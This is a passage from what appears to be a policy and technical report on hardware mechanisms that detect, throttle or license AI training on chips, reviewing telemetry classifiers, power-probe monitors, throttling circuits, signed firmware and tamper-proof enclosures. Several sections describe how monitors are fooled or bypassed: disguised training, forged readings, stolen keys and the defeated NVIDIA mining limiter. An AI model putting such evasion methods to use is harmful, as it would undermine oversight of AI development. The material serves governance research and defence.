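A ban on rewriting any weights would disable both fast-weight layers and test-time training, but it would be hard to enforce because a chip can't readily distinguish a fast-weight matrix from other temporary data. Fixing only the main weights in the circuits would be easier to enforce, but fast-weight layers could still use the writable memory. Test-time training could too, if the designer put the changeable feedforward weights there and provided enough general-purpose circuits for the backward pass.

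A regulator could instead allow test-time training but require the chip to erase the changes after each conversation. Otherwise, the operator could save them and gradually fine-tune the model.

### Is pre-training still a useful place to draw the line?

One view is that restrictions on pre-training would remain useful even if they didn't cover reinforcement learning, because developers need pre-training to build large new models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the large difference in network traffic applies mainly to pre-training that changes all the weights, and that bandwidth limits may not work against reinforcement learning or adapters.

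The runs described here support the narrower case for restricting pre-training. INTELLECT-2 started from a strong reasoning model and improved it only slightly. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage, compared with 327 for continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization combined. Those figures exclude the original pre-training, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can replace it. Forward-only methods haven't replaced pre-training either.

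Ansari takes the opposing view in his April 2026 taxonomy. He warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as fine-tuning becomes more powerful and models gain more from extra computation during inference. He adds that mixture-of-experts models make it less clear which computation regulators should count.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that models become more capable after training when they reason for longer, make repeated attempts, or use tools and memory. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more inference. He still considers limits on training computation useful for identifying models that need closer scrutiny, but insufficient by themselves.

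Ansari's argument combines two problems. The first is that preventing training would matter less if inference could provide the same capability. Hardware could still distinguish inference from training in that case, because a chip that attempts a question 100 times is only running inference. The second is that reinforcement learning and test-time training mix inference with changes to the weights, which makes the distinction harder to enforce.

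The evidence for the second problem is stronger. Generation already takes most of the time in many reinforcement learning runs, and INTELLECT-2 ran it on separate machines that never computed a gradient. But no run described here produced a large new model without conventional pre-training. A barrier to pre-training could therefore limit which new models developers can build but do much less to stop them from improving existing ones.

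How useful that would be depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model without further pre-training. We can't tell from INTELLECT-2, because its training run was short and started from a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A better test would apply increasing amounts of reinforcement learning to the same pre-trained model and see when its scores stopped rising. The date of a restriction also matters, since developers could keep improving any model whose weights were public before it took effect.

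## Circuits and firmware that recognise training and slow it

A manufacturer could also sell a chip that can train, but add circuits or firmware that detect training and then slow the chip down or report the training. Unlike removing memory, links or precision, this wouldn't limit honest users unless the detector made a mistake. The approach needs a signal that differs between training and inference, a classifier to interpret it, and a response that the operator can't switch off.

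### Signals from a working chip

A chip's power use follows a regular cycle during training. For each batch, the forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, and the chip draws a lot of power. The optimizer update then moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the power drops briefly before the next batch. Inference has no optimizer update, and its activity rises and falls with users' requests.

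An inspector can detect these differences using sensors built into the chip, which report its power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. A probe clamped around the power cable can also measure the supply current, up to millions of times a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used network traffic for their alerts.

Timing can help when the inspector trusts neither the chip nor its server. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the GPU puzzles that take a known amount of work and timing the answers. Late answers suggest that the GPU is busy with something else. They don't show whether it is training, so the method would be most useful for checking chips that the operator says are idle. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

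### Classifying work from built-in sensors

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings from NVIDIA's standard monitoring software, sampled once a second. The readings don't reveal the weights or data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and either 16 or 19 others, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining (the paper gives both numbers). In 59 of the training workloads, they tried to disguise the training as something else. The classifier was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a run by checking features of the readings in sequence, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls.

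The classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on undisguised work from that model, it was at least 99.4% accurate.

Over five rounds, researchers invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It always recognised disguises it had already seen, and its accuracy on unfamiliar ones averaged 92.2%. In the hardest cases, where the designer of the disguise had studied the classifier, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

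Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much less successful, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But the researchers who designed the classifier also designed the disguises, and they tested only four of this kind, on at most eight GPUs. A state with thousands of chips might find better disguises.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the evader faces a physical limit because training takes three times as much energy per token as inference. But the sensors don't count tokens, and a chip that serves three times as many tokens as another trains on uses about as much energy. Total energy therefore reveals training only if the inspector knows how many tokens the chip processed for users.

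A more basic problem is that the readings pass through the operator's software. Monfared and colleagues point out that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them. This matters less when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the server. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring the chips' owner would require hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending them out, and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

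### Measuring the supply current

A probe that belongs to the inspector avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 1,610 five-second traces at 10 million samples a second. Of these, 930 recorded undisguised work, including 25 workloads unrelated to AI and both training and inference on 17 language models. The other 680 recorded disguised training.

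Their classifier separated undisguised training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on language models it had not been trained on. The drop in current during the optimizer update was especially useful. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, and accuracy barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper, slower probe might be enough. Slower sampling might also reveal fewer secrets, which matters because other researchers have recovered network designs and weights from similar physical signals.

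The researchers tested four disguises, each with a classifier trained on examples of only the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for signs of the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers developed the rule for that disguise, so the result is weaker evidence about untested disguises.

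The four methods of disguising training also cut its speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long even if the inspector did nothing.

### Checking work against a declaration

Both classifiers had to learn to recognise training. The inspector could instead record the chip's current during the work that the operator says it will do, then raise an alarm whenever the current looks different. This requires no examples of disguised training.

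*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling with a small language model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, for each of the five disguises tested. In a separate test, it detected all 188 short periods of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds.

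It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test included 28 minutes of decoding and no prefill. There were no false alarms during the decoding, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. On 10,000 chips, that rate would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour.

The method depends on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some declared work, the monitor may raise constant alarms whenever that work runs, so the inspector will notice the mistake. Other errors are harder to spot. When Kimpson included idling in the data that set the alarm's threshold but not in the data the monitor used to learn what normal work looks like, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no alarms on declared work either. An operator who secretly trained during the recording could cause a similar failure.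 Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

Recordings also go out of date. With a few minutes of recording from one day, the monitor raised alarms on 29% of decoding on other days. An operator with many models would need recordings of all of them, and new ones whenever the work changed. Kimpson tested only one model, with 168 million weights, and his disguises didn't adapt to the monitor.

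An alarm from this system means that the chip is running undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares the alarms to anomalies under nuclear safeguards, which lead to an investigation rather than an immediate finding of guilt.

### Slowing the chip down

Reporting is enough if inspectors can visit. An exporter without inspectors would need the chip to respond by itself.

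*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) proposes four small circuits that slow a chip's memory system. They are meant to restrain AI models that behave dangerously, but they could also respond to training. Three act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that all the chip's cores share. One makes most of the cache unavailable, so the chip must repeatedly fetch the same data from HBM. Another makes the cache respond more slowly, and the third limits how often it can send out data. The fourth circuit limits access to a smaller memory inside each core.

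| Change to the cache | Loss of prefill speed | Loss of decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth of the capacity | 80% | 3% |
| Eight times the delay | 3% | 80% |
| One-eighth of the data rate | 66% | 19% |

These results come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100. Each circuit needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on such a chip. The chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the ordinary programs tested, such as those for graphics and scientific computing, slowed down far less than the language model.

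Ma, Forzani and colleagues didn't simulate training. The matrix multiplications in training resemble those in prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow both. The chip would therefore need a classifier to determine when to limit the cache.

A manufacturer could instead leave the limit on permanently in chips meant only for decoding. If training slowed as much as prefill did, it would take about five times as many chip-hours, while decoding would lose only 3% of its speed. Other chips would have to do the prefill. The limit would also slow decoding more in very large batches, because in the simulation decoding began to behave like prefill somewhere between 512 and 1,024 requests per batch.

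### False alarms and missed training

A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds. At Rahman and Tajdari's false alarm rate of 3.06%, a chip that did only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. If one alarm locked the chip until an inspector arrived, honest users could hardly use it.

The chip could instead slow down only during the windows that the classifier flags. If it flags a share d of the time, and the chip then runs at a fraction s of its normal speed, the chip-hour multiplier is:

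1 / (1 − d + ds)

The table applies this to their results. The 20% speed corresponds to the largest slowdown that any of the four throttling circuits caused in simulation. The 1% speed comes from Ansari's description of a licensing proposal by the research organization RAND.

| Work on the chip | Share of time flagged | Multiplier at 20% speed | Multiplier at 1% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inference | 3.06% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
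| Training in the main test | 98.9% | 4.8 | 48 |
| Hardest disguises, upper end | 87% | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Hardest disguises, lower end | 43% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The limit slows honest users only slightly on average, but tightening it helps little if the classifier misses most of the training. Lowering it from 20% to 1% of full speed raises the multiplier for the best disguise only from 1.5 to 1.7. If that disguise slowed training as much as Gargiulo and Kulp's did, the total multiplier would be about 2.4 to 5.7. At the growth rate Ansari reports, that is a delay of roughly 8 to 15 months.

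Combining results over a longer period would help. In an hour, the classifier would flag about 4 of 120 windows of honest inference and 52 of 120 windows of training with the best disguise. But the errors probably aren't independent, so the two would be harder to tell apart than these counts suggest. An honest workload that resembles training in one window will tend to resemble it in the next, so a few users might get most of the false alarms. Likewise, a disguise that works on one chip will probably work on every similar chip in the same run.

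Prefill is especially likely to cause false alarms because it keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training does. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings, the one trained on disguises flagged all of his prefill as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of it but completely missed one run of hidden training. A classifier that did well in the laboratory may therefore still need adjustment for each site.

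Some false alarms would come from the rules rather than the classifier. Models with test-time training run a backward pass while they answer users, so a classifier would correctly label this as training even if a treaty allowed it. But a chip that generates attempts for reinforcement learning runs only inference, so even a perfect classifier would not flag it.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

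NVIDIA has already sold chips that detected a particular kind of work and slowed it down. In early 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards in stores, partly because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many. That February, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that recognized Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

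Within weeks, NVIDIA released a test version of the driver that accidentally lifted the limit on some cards. It then introduced revised cards with a stronger limiter. By August 2021, mining programs had recovered about 70% of the normal speed on these cards. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. The revised limiter therefore worked fully for a few months and partly for about a year. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the reason for the limit.

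The miners got past NVIDIA's limiter by changing their software, without altering the chips, and everyone else could download the result. They were seeking ordinary profit, and a state trying to build a leading AI model would have much more money and engineering talent. Ethereum mining was also easier to detect than training would be, because it is one specific algorithm and training can take many forms.

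The company also sold separate mining cards without display outputs, and restricted some of them much more heavily. The CMP 170HX used the same basic chip design as the A100, but had far less memory, a slow connection to the host computer, and a severe limit on an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Owners have recovered part of the lost speed by writing programs that avoid this instruction. The limits built into the card's hardware have been harder to remove than the mining limiter, but they also made the card much less useful for work other than mining.

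### Fuses and signed firmware

Manufacturers often make cheaper versions of a chip by blowing fuses at the factory to switch off some of its circuits. A fuse could also permanently disable a fast link or leave a throttling circuit on, although it can't recognise training. The owner would have to physically repair every chip to undo a fuse that disconnects the circuit directly, but if firmware reads the fuse and applies the limit, the owner only has to defeat the firmware.

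Signed firmware is easier to update. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key before running the firmware. Ansari notes that the H100 already checks its firmware this way, using keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at the factory. To remove a limit, the operator would need the manufacturer's secret key or a flaw in the checking process. If the flaw were in permanent circuits, an update couldn't fix it.

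### Licences that expire

A licence lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it has to get permission again. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could measure arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy or clock cycles. Clock cycles are easy to count and roughly proportional to the amount of computation.

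The regulator signs each licence so that the operator can't forge one. Each licence also includes the chip's identity, so that the operator can't use it on other chips, and a serial number, so that the chip can reject old licences. Intel has sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on its processors when customers buy a licence.

A licence by itself doesn't separate training from inference, because an allowance large enough to serve many users is also large enough for a training run. A licence is useful because a regulator can refuse to renew it when an alarm or an inspection reveals training. Shorter licences strengthen this threat but create more work for honest operators. With a three-month licence, an operator could still train at full speed for up to three months before the chip stopped.

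An operator could get around the system by stealing the regulator's key, making the meter count too slowly, or disconnecting the throttle. Ansari describes a design that would make physical changes harder by spreading thousands of small off-switches across the chip. Each would check the licence and control a different piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand switches of 40,000 transistors each would amount to about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An operator without the key would probably have to bypass most of the switches on every chip.

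### A secure processor beside the chip

A separate processor could also enforce licences and run classifiers. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a secure processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor, which could block or encrypt them. It could, for example, limit the total number of operations in a training run or the number of chips that work together.

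The rules would be in the secure processor's firmware, which the parties to an agreement could update. Each update would need signatures from a minimum number of them, so no single government could change the rules alone. The chip might stop working unless it installed an update every three months. Owners could always return to a basic version that only limited cluster size, so that the parties couldn't use updates to force ever stricter rules on them.

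If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger circuits that erased the secret keys and blew many tiny fuses on the AI chip, disabling it permanently. To bypass these protections, the operator would have to get inside without setting off the sensors, find a flaw in the secure processor's firmware, or obtain enough of the signing keys.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they are not yet sure how secure it could be without making the chips too expensive or slow. The processor also has to recognize forbidden training before it can stop it. It would have access to much more information than an outside probe, including the program itself, which should make training harder to disguise.

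### Chips that run only approved weights

A stricter rule would let the chip run only models that a regulator had approved. The regulator would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if even one weight changes, and sign it. When an operator loaded a model, the chip would compute its fingerprint and run the model only if the regulator had signed that fingerprint.

A chip that runs only signed weights would not need to recognise training from its power use, because training produces new weights at every step and each version would need a new signature. The signature requirement would also hinder reinforcement learning, since the chips that generate attempts need new weights every round. Fine-tuning with forward passes alone would fail for the same reason.

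It is difficult, though, for the chip to distinguish weights from other data. Attention multiplies matrices that the chip has just computed, so an operator could load unapproved weights as ordinary data and multiply by those. The regulator would therefore have to approve the program as well as the weights, and make sure that the program couldn't treat a user's input as a new model. A mistake in an approved program could let an operator bypass the lock without changing the hardware. Without such a mistake, an operator would need the signing key or physical access to the circuits that check the signature.

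Honest users would lose a lot of flexibility. A company with thousands of customers might need a signature for every customer's adapter, and researchers couldn't try a new kind of model without permission. The lock would suit a data center that serves a few popular models much better than it would suit a general cloud service.

### Trusted manufacture and protection against tampering

All these locks depend on secrets and circuits that somebody put in the chip. If a manufacturer secretly added a second key, its government could unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed restricted. Buyers would worry about a hidden off-switch or a way to spy on them. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose open designs that any party can examine, along with random inspections of the supply chain. An open design helps only if someone checks that the factory followed it, which is difficult when a chip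 has billions of transistors. A country with its own advanced chip factory could also make chips without the lock.

The other problem, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, is that chip security usually protects users from outsiders, but here the attackers may be the users who own the chips. They can switch the chips off and practice attacks on as many as they are willing to destroy. NVIDIA's existing protections for confidential computing don't cover advanced physical attacks, and Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who broke these protections cheaply.

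How much protection a chip needs depends on whether its owner minds getting caught. An owner who wants to cheat in secret has to avoid leaving signs of tampering, so sturdy seals and regular inspections may be enough. A state that openly leaves a treaty doesn't care about leaving such signs, so only a chip that disables itself, or stops working when its licence expires, would still hinder it.

These protections will also take years to reach data centers. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough chips have them. Probes on power cables could monitor existing chips much sooner, but they can only raise an alarm, so someone must still be able to act on it.
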